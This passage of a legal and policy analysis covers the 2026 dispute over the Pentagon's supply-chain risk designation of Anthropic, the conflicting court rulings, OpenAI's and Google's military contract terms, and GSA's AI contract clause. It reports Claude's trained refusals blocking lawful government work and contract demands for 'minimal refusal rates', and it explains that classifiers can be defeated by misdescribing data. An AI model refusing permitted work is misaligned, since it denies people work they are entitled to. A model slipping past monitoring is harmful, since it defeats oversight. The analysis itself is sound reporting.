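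Lin set the designation aside and said she would issue a permanent injunction. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had left the Pentagon's listing in place while officials repaired their procedure, but Lin thought that remedy too weak here because the legal errors were substantive. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still stop using Claude, end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and choose a vendor that accepts "all lawful uses".

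### The case against Lin's ruling

Critics of the ruling can point out that a supplier may endanger an operation without meaning to. Thayer argued that this is true whenever a vendor can withhold a critical technology, change it or attach conditions to its use. This is a persuasive description of the Pentagon's practical problem, because a refusal in the middle of an operation does the same damage whether the engineer who trained the model to refuse was malicious or cautious.

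But Section 3252 deals with a narrower danger than operational risk in general. Thayer leaves out the word "adversary", and his argument works only if "otherwise subvert" covers a condition that the supplier announced before the sale. A purchaser who thinks a condition is dangerous can already buy something else.

The government's best reply is that the Pentagon can stop buying Claude and still receive it inside another company's product. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already limit contractors' dealings with excluded companies. Her second answer is weaker than her first. The rule she cited stops contractors from giving a barred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and the ordinary version of Claude might well be one. A designation that covered only subcontractors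 working on sensitive systems would have been easier to defend than what Hegseth did.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, two weeks after Lin's preliminary injunction, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's petition, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduced the order, in which the three judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

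The court heard argument on 19 May. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that Hegseth had a duty to look for less intrusive measures and could simply have declined to buy the product, according to Bloomberg Government. Two days later, the court asked for more briefs. In early June the Pentagon told Anthropic what it had decided on the company's request for reconsideration. A second petition followed, and the court combined it with the first.

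The D.C. Circuit rejected both petitions on 25 September. In an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as the kind of risk Section 4713 covers, whether the department used the model itself or received it through contractors.

Katsas relied on the refusals trained into Claude, which had blocked government tasks more than once, and on the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Both could have happened without Anthropic wishing the military harm. Katsas was asking whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company's design choices would interfere with a lawful task.

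He also gave Hegseth considerable latitude. The majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the dangers of a new technology, and said he "did not transgress any limits on his authority". This is consistent with the panel's attitude in April. A court this deferential will probably not ask, as Lin did, whether the Pentagon's own tests would have caught a harmful change.

On due process, Katsas held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to contest them. "Promptly" is generous, since Anthropic did not see the reasons until about two weeks after the exclusion took effect, and the result of its request for reconsideration came in June. Section 4713 allows notice after an exclusion only where an urgent interest requires immediate action. The six-month phase-out is hard to reconcile with such urgency,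 though the Pentagon's defenders could say that the urgent step was to stop Claude spreading into new systems.

Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, he found, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term it considered essential, not on the company's support for tighter regulation of AI. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for taking this dispute to the public, not for its general views on regulation, which officials had known about for years while they praised and cleared the company. Katsas's finding that Anthropic's policy views were not the motive does not quite rule out the motive Lin identified.

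### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sharply criticised the designation at the argument in May. She had also sat on the panel that refused to suspend it in April, but a judge can refuse to suspend a designation before the case is decided and still think the company should win. Many of the outsiders who filed briefs also criticised the designation. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including some from former military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer's supported the government.

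The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court records, says in its summary of the D.C. Circuit case that Henderson argued Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition. That would mean she agreed with the majority on the main statutory question, so the summary is probably missing a "not". If she did place Anthropic outside the definition, her disagreement challenges Katsas's reading more directly than Lin's ruling does, because Henderson and Katsas were interpreting the same text, while Lin was interpreting an older and narrower law.

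### The case against the D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected within a week. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. CCIA had already supported Anthropic in April, as one of the Industry Trade Associations (2026) that filed a joint brief for the company.

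Katsas has a good textual answer. The 2018 law says "any person", so a company can pose a risk without being an enemy of the United States, and judges normally assume that Congress chooses different words deliberately. "Manipulate" can also describe things people do openly and for decent reasons. A provider that trains its model to refuse certain orders has shaped the product's design in a way that denies the customer a function.

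The rest of the list makes that reading harder to accept. The other acts are sabotage, extracting data and maliciously introducing functions, and a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the items before it. It is also odd to say that a company "manipulates" the design of its own product when it builds the product as it said it would. The phrase fits much better with the fear that Anthropic might alter a later version against the customer's wishes. The Pentagon made that argument too, but Katsas gave more prominence to the refusals already in Claude.

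CCIA's worry about breadth is therefore fair. Most large AI models refuse some requests. If a trained refusal and a disputed contract term are enough to create a risk, the real limits on the power are the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. If judges defer heavily to the government on those findings, suppliers have little protection. The government's point about subcontractors is stronger in this case than in California, because Section 4713 expressly lets an agency keep an excluded supplier out of its subcontracts. Declining to buy Claude would not do that.

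Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe other kinds of threat. Even if a dictionary lists a meaning for a word, Congress may not have used the word that way in a law about supply chain security. Katsas could reply that Congress often writes a rule broader than the problem that prompted it, and that judges have to apply the rule.

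Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* raised the more practical concern that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Strictly, the ruling gives them no reason for this caution, because Katsas found that Anthropic's speech did not cause the government's action. But a contractor that refuses a term and publicly explains why cannot know whether a later court will decide the government was reacting to the refusal or to the explanation.

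### Where the courts disagree

The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than their results suggest. Lin's conclusion about the definition depends on the words "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252, and she could have reached it while agreeing with everything Katsas wrote about Section 4713. The D.C. Circuit was never asked to rule on two of the measures she struck down, Trump's order and the ban on contractors' other dealings.

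The two rulings do conflict on motive, which is a question of fact. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and Michael's memorandum supported both. If he was retaliating for speech under one statute, he was presumably doing so under the other, and the First Amendment applies equally to each. Katsas's account is simpler and matches what the Pentagon had been demanding since the autumn. Lin's explains more of the evidence, in particular the orders that went far beyond Pentagon contracts and the memorandum's complaints about the press. Katsas did not have to explain those orders because he was reviewing only the narrowest of the government's measures. Perhaps Hegseth would have excluded Claude from Pentagon systems over the contract term alone, and the wider measures were punishment. Neither court adopted this view, but it fits the facts fairly well.

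The judges also gave different weight to Claude's past refusals, such as those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals there show that a trained refusal can stop lawful government work, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted to refuse less.

The clearest legal disagreement is about due process. Lin required notice before the exclusion, while Katsas accepted notice afterwards. The difference may depend on urgency, since *Hesai* allows officials to act first when they can show a particular need. To follow its own August decision, the D.C. Circuit has to explain what made the Pentagon's need so pressing in March. Anthropic sent the panel a letter about new authority the day after *Hesai* came out, presumably to make this point.

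The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, has not yet ruled. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April without asking for an emergency suspension, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind judges in California, so both rulings can stand unless the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes.

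On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc), and its petition is pending. Morse expects them to agree, but a rehearing would not by itself let Anthropic back into Pentagon contracts. The panel never suspended the designation, so it would stay in force during the rehearing unless the full court ordered otherwise.

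## The terms other providers accepted from the Pentagon

On the night of 27 February, a few hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. In a post on X, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement". The Pentagon therefore seemed to have granted OpenAI the same two limits it had blacklisted a rival for wanting earlier that day.

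### What OpenAI signed

The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. The limits that follow mostly refer to existing rules. The Pentagon may not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Intelligence staff must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, and may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

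The weapons clause therefore forbids only what another rule already forbids. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. Anthropic's restriction would have applied regardless of the Pentagon's policy.

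Amodei objected that Hegseth could rewrite the policy on his own. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its terms. The published extract only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

The surveillance clause caused more trouble because it covered only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this left out the location, browsing and financial records that data brokers sell. After a public backlash, Altman went back to Under Secretary Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences. One provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The other records the Pentagon's understanding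 that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought commercially. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. Altman told his staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

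Michael's risk memorandum on Anthropic was dated the same day, 2 March. In it, he called the company's restrictions an "operational veto", at about the time he was agreeing with another company on a limit for bought data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the fight "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

The official's explanation is plausible if the Pentagon cared mainly about who sets the rules. The sentences in OpenAI's amendment begin by citing applicable law and are worded as the department's own understanding, so the Pentagon can say it accepted no outsider's rule. But buying Americans' data is generally legal, and the amendment forbids at least some uses of that data. Either the Pentagon accepted a restriction that goes beyond the law, which it had said no supplier could impose, or the words "consistent with applicable laws" cancel the restriction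 whenever the law is looser. The text allows both readings, which may be why both sides could agree to it so quickly.

### A lawful search under each set of terms

Suppose a Pentagon security office buys a year of phone-location records from a broker. The records cover several million Americans. The office asks a model to pick out everyone who often passes certain military bases, work out where they live, and show who meets whom.

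The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told the D.C. Circuit that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get, in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They also said that intelligence agencies interpret the Constitution's protection for such data narrowly. CDT's Samir Jain told Fortune (2026) that letting AI analyse the purchased data may in effect be mass surveillance, and that the law does not prohibit it. An agency's lawyers could well approve an AI search of that data.

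| Terms | Search aimed at Americans | Search for foreign agents that also takes in Americans |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses", no exceptions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, depending on what counts as "mass" |
| OpenAI's wording of 28 February | Probably allowed, since bought data may not be "private information" | Probably allowed |
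| OpenAI's wording with the 2 March amendment | Forbidden on a natural reading | Arguably allowed, since nobody is monitoring Americans "deliberately" |

The amendment removes most of the difference between the two companies' terms when the office sets out to track Americans, but much less of it when the office is looking for foreigners. An analyst looking for a few foreign agents has to search everybody's records, and the model may produce the same map of Americans' homes and contacts in the process. Lawyers and employees pointed out this problem with the use of words like "intentional" and "deliberate", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. US intelligence services may already process Americans' data that they collect "incidentally", as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

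Amodei told his staff that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said this was the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most, and he found the request "very suspicious". The offer is known only from his account. The request could also have been innocent, since military analysts routinely work with bulk data and many foreign datasets contain some Americans. A ban on analysing those datasets could have blocked ordinary foreign intelligence work, or at least caused disputes about it. Still, if Amodei is right about the offer, the companies differed in substance as well as tone, because the phrase covered the search in the last column and OpenAI's amendment arguably doesn't.

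OpenAI maintains that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and never planned to use the company's models for it. This may be true, but an official who does not regard the analysis of purchased records as "surveillance" could sincerely say the same and still approve such analysis.

### The safety layer and the charge of "safety theater"

OpenAI mainly argues that limits on the Pentagon's use should not depend on contract wording alone. It says it has kept full control of its "safety stack", the model's trained behaviour and the screening software around it. The Pentagon reaches the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, separate programs that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances also stay involved. The company will not install models on "edge devices", hardware in the field such as drones, and it argues that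 a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on such a device. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other labs, which it said had reduced their guardrails and relied on usage policies, and claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave this comparison some support when it found that Anthropic's policy bound the Pentagon only on paper. If officials ran the location search on Claude Gov, Anthropic's stricter ban would depend on their honesty, whereas OpenAI might at least notice such a search on its own system.

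Amodei thought it probably would not. In the staff memo that leaked on 4 March, he wrote that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model lacks information on whether a human will review its answer before someone acts on it, whether the data describe Americans, and how the customer got them. Users can often defeat a refusal just by misdescribing the data. In the location example, a classifier might detect from the coordinates that the phones were in Ohio, but not whether their owners were citizens or whether a court had authorised the search.

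These are good reasons to doubt filters, including Anthropic's, but a contractual ban might not stop a dishonest official either. A ban works on honest officials, who know where their data came from and can tell that the contract forbids the search. A filter may catch a user who ignores the contract, if the misuse shows in the text. OpenAI has a weaker ban than the one Anthropic wanted and, if its description is accurate, much stronger monitoring.

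The public replies mostly avoided this question. Altman said on 5 March that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan read this as a veiled answer to Amodei's remark about Altman's "dictator-style praise to Trump". Amodei apologised the same day for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his considered views. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The Decoder reported that the parties had three months to settle the technical mechanisms, among other things. So when OpenAI said on 28 February that it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, it and the Pentagon had not yet worked out all the safeguards.

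Some of the contract documents became public in September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February with a section headed "System Oversight". The government redacted the whole section, so the heading is consistent with OpenAI's account but does not confirm it. The amendment also lets OpenAI place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. OpenAI presents its engineers as a safeguard, but their job under the amendment is to help government staff set up and use the system.

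These terms are hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. Michael had counted Anthropic's cleared engineers as a risk, yet the Pentagon agreed to take OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also accepted a cloud service whose filters the provider can change at any time. OpenAI could in principle block a request in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic had no technical means of doing. The Pentagon's best defence is that OpenAI had agreed to the principle of lawful use, so commanders could expect its filters to follow the law. That defence makes trust in the supplier the real issue, as government lawyers eventually argued in California.

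Before its public break with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of the contract in the released papers calls for "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that both sides signed a version with the same number on 6 February. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the version containing the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

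### Google, xAI and the eight agreements of May

By 23 February, the day before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, Elon Musk's xAI had reached a deal to put its Grok models on classified systems. In late April, Google confirmed a deal that gives the Pentagon access to Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over how the military uses Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

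A Google spokesperson said that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. But that statement is not binding, and the reported terms would allow the location search. Google has been more selective about what it builds itself. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It seems willing to sell a general-purpose model for any lawful use but not to design a particular weapon. That distinction will be hard to maintain if a customer can use the model to help design one.

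On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then included xAI), Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Reflection. All eight are to deploy their technology for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which hold more tightly restricted data.

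There were fewer replacements for Claude than the list suggests. It includes a chipmaker and several companies best known for cloud computing, and the announcement did not explain what each would supply. Warren noted in July that Reflection had not publicly released any model.

Very little is public about the limits in these contracts. Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they allowed incidental surveillance of Americans, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon had not offered to Anthropic. For Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection, the announcement's three words are almost all that is public. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the xAI and Google documents it received, but it was still waiting for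 their classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

The agreements gave the Pentagon other suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon says it wants to avoid "AI vendor lock", a sensible aim for a buyer that had just found one supplier's terms unacceptable. The agreements also gave it bargaining power. Warren cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

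### Staff opposition

Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's two red lines, and Townhall put the number of signatories from OpenAI and Google at almost 500. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of the two companies filed a court brief in its support. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among them. The employees warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American "industrial and scientific competitiveness", according to *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI had also told the government that it opposed the designation. But the brief was about the government's treatment of Anthropic, and a win in court would not have changed the contracts of the employees' own companies.

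OpenAI's 2 March amendment is the only known change of terms that followed a protest. Both staff and the public had complained, and there is no good way to separate the influence of the two groups. Altman was perhaps unusually open to criticism because he had said he shared Anthropic's worries and then published contract language that critics could check against them.

Google's staff had no such text to refer to. On 27 April more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google confirmed the deal the next day, and nothing public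 suggests that the letter changed its terms.

A staff revolt forced Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-footage programme, in 2018. This time, the leadership did not give way to staff (Fortune, 2026). Refusing the Pentagon would have achieved less by April 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the same networks. Google's managers had also seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

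## The contract clause proposed for civilian agencies

The Pentagon got "any lawful use" terms by negotiating with one provider after another. For civilian agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write similar terms into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published a draft on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

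In the notice *Join us for Industry Listening Sessions about Increasing Competition*, Koses (2020), writing as GSA's senior procurement executive, called the agency "America's buyer". GSA's best-known tool is the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-running contracts in which vendors agree prices and terms with GSA in advance. An agency that wants a chatbot can order one under these contracts and use most of the terms already agreed.

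GSA can change all Schedule contracts at once through a "mass modification", and Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reported that it planned to add the AI clause to every existing and new Schedule contract this way. Vendors would have had 60 days to accept, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA also negotiates discounts directly with AI companies under a programme called OneGov, and FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under those deals. Because GSA handles so much of the buying, a single clause can set the terms for most of the AI that civilian agencies use.

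*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) dates the first version of the draft to January, before the government's break with Anthropic. The draft's timing still made it look like a response to that dispute, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) introduced it as following the government's "very public breakup" with the company. It is unclear whether the January version already contained the terms providers later found hardest to accept.

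### The March draft

The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or its provider. On paper, this went further than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, which does not by itself guarantee that the model will answer.

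GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. A provider could therefore have left trained refusals in place, but it could no longer have relied on its usage policy to forbid a lawful request or on screening software to block one. Under this odd distinction, OpenAI, which says it relies heavily on screening software for its Pentagon work, would have lost more than a company that trains its model to refuse. GSA would also have allowed trained refusals, which the D.C. Circuit later counted against Claude.

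The clause overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement, including the terms of a "Service Provider". A Service Provider was any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if it had no contract with the government. The contractor was responsible for that company's compliance with the whole clause.

GSA also prohibited foreign AI systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Crowell & Moring pointed out that GSA did not explain how to determine where an AI system is "produced". Read literally, the ban covered open-source software written abroad, which probably every large AI system contains.

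The draft left providers one way to keep their restrictions. Its last paragraph let the agency and the contractor agree, when placing an order, to revise several parts of the clause, including the part with the licence and the ban on refusals. A provider would have needed the agency's agreement for each order. The parties could not change the rule on foreign AI.

### The case for uniform terms

GSA said it aimed to protect government data, and its case on this point is strong. An agency's prompts can reveal whom it is investigating or what it plans to do. The March draft barred companies from training models on those prompts, limited which staff could read them, and required deletion when the contract ended. A contracting officer at a small agency, negotiating alone, has little chance of getting such terms from a large provider. Standard terms also prevent a provider from weakening its commitments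 mid-contract by changing the terms it posts online.

Defending the licence requires a different argument, the Pentagon's argument about accountability applied to civilian work. The best civilian example to support it is probably Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Anthropic and the government dealt with those without such a clause.

GSA was also following an executive order of July 2025 that barred agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", so its draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems truthful and politically neutral. The draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma.

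Contractors objected to the draft's breadth, the ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence and the informal way GSA was making the rule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA extended the comment period from 20 March to 3 April and postponed the mass modification. On 17 June it published a new draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

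### What the June redraft changed

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and the alerts by Letson and Pullin compare the two drafts. The law firms agree on nearly all the changes.

| | March draft | June redraft |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | When a large language model processes government data, unless the model is part of a common product or incidental to the purchase |
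| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
| Refusals based on company policy | Banned, with no duty to retrain | Disputed: one firm says the ban stayed, another that it went |
| Conflicting commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed; no core components under an adversary government's control |
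| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Contractor passes down duties that depend on the supplier's role, or gets a signed statement of compliance |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must "ensure" it |
| Cost of removing a system that fails the neutrality rules | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contractor pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap |
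| Contractor's property | Keeps its base models | Also keeps its existing data, and need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Changes for a single order | By agreement, for some paragraphs | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |

The narrower licence is the most important change because it limits when the precedence rule applies, which is only where the clause conflicts with a provider's policy. Under the March draft, any restriction on a lawful use conflicted with the licence, but under the June draft a conflict arises only if the contracted work includes something the provider forbids. The parties' description of the work therefore determines whether there is a conflict, and a provider that sees the description knows what it is agreeing to. A vague description, such as "analytical support", could restore much of the March licence's breadth.

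The law firms also disagree about whether GSA kept the ban on refusals, and this is harder to settle. Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that GSA left largely unchanged. Pullin and colleagues, writing three weeks later, say that it was removed along with the "any lawful" licence. Pullin's reading is perhaps more likely to be right, since her firm had singled out the ban as a major problem in March and was looking for it. She and her colleagues still advised contractors to record government requests that their models decline.

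The redraft's terms on political neutrality were worse for contractors, who would have had to guarantee the behaviour of models that most of them did not train. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no current model can meet an absolute duty to be "truthful", because they all make factual errors. It also argued that "neutral" and "ideological dogmas" are too subjective to test.

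### The clause in force since October

Neither draft took effect. At the end of September, GSA issued a third version as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use it at once and also add it to existing contracts. It took effect on 19 October. GSA scheduled a mass modification for 6 November to add it to the Schedule contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

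None of the changes that Will described brings back the March licence. The clause still overrides a company's terms of service where the two conflict.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and accepted many of them. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, so it normally doesn't cover a consultant who uses a chatbot to draft a report. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. If an agency ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order.

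Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had worried that the June draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA partly addressed their concern by not requiring contractors to pass the foreign-control rules down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Open-weight models are not exempt, and few developers publish their training data, so the exemption may cover few models.

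The revised clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the new wording left officials "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor, though less than before.

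They have some reason to worry, because GSA also strengthened the government's power to suspend a model. The June draft allowed a suspension until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues", but the October clause allows one "at any time". An official who dislikes a model's answers no longer has to point to a fault that the contractor could fix.

The objections to the licence and the ban on foreign components largely succeeded in June, but GSA did not address those about neutrality until October. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, which it did not do. GSA also left much of the problem unresolved for companies that sell someone else's model.

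### A reseller between two contracts

Suppose a ten-person company sells a benefits agency a tool for reading case files, under an order worth $400,000. The tool sends each file to a large provider's hosted model. The provider's usage policy, which the company accepted with a click, forbids scoring individuals for likely criminal behaviour. The agency's investigators begin asking the tool to rank claimants by how likely they are to be committing fraud. In this example the law allows the ranking, but the provider's filter blocks the requests.

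The March draft would have put the company in breach because the ranking is a lawful purpose, the block comes from a discretionary policy, and the company is responsible for its provider. The clause would have overridden the usage policy only between the agency and the company. The provider, which never signed the clause, could close the company's account if the company tried to get around the filter. Unless the agency agreed to change the order, the company would have to breach one contract to comply with the other.

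Under the June draft, the company can decline to do the ranking if the order was for summaries of case files, because the ranking falls outside the licence. If the order promised "fraud detection", the conflict remains.

The company would also have had to get the provider to accept the duties for model developers, or to sign a statement that it met them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that neither is realistic, because the major providers don't negotiate their standard terms or write compliance statements for individual customers. A small customer also could not give the agency 30 days' warning of a material change to the model, as the draft required, when it might learn of the change from the provider's release notes. The coalition asked for a safe harbour, under which a contractor would not be liable if its provider refused to cooperate.

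GSA gave resellers some relief in October, but the company in this example must still pass the duties down to its provider. The clause now treats any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract as a subcontractor, and the provider receives the case files. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead, the developer would never see the files and would presumably have no duties under the clause. The company must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and documented checks help it to show compliance. But it remains responsible for carrying out the clause, and it is unclear whether a provider's refusal to sign would excuse it. If the agency ended the order for cause, the ten-person company could owe up to $100,000 in removal costs.

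The association also suggested that GSA negotiate government terms with the leading providers itself and publish a list of those that had accepted. This seems the better solution, because GSA has bargaining power that a small reseller lacks and already makes deals directly with providers. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that in late October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, whose models it had suspended in February, to give agencies 40% off Claude usage. But a discount for agencies does not change the terms on which a reseller gets the model inside its own product.

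## The June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models, and that night Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In the disputes over contract terms, by contrast, the government wanted Anthropic to restrict its models less.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block hacking.

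### The voluntary preview of new models

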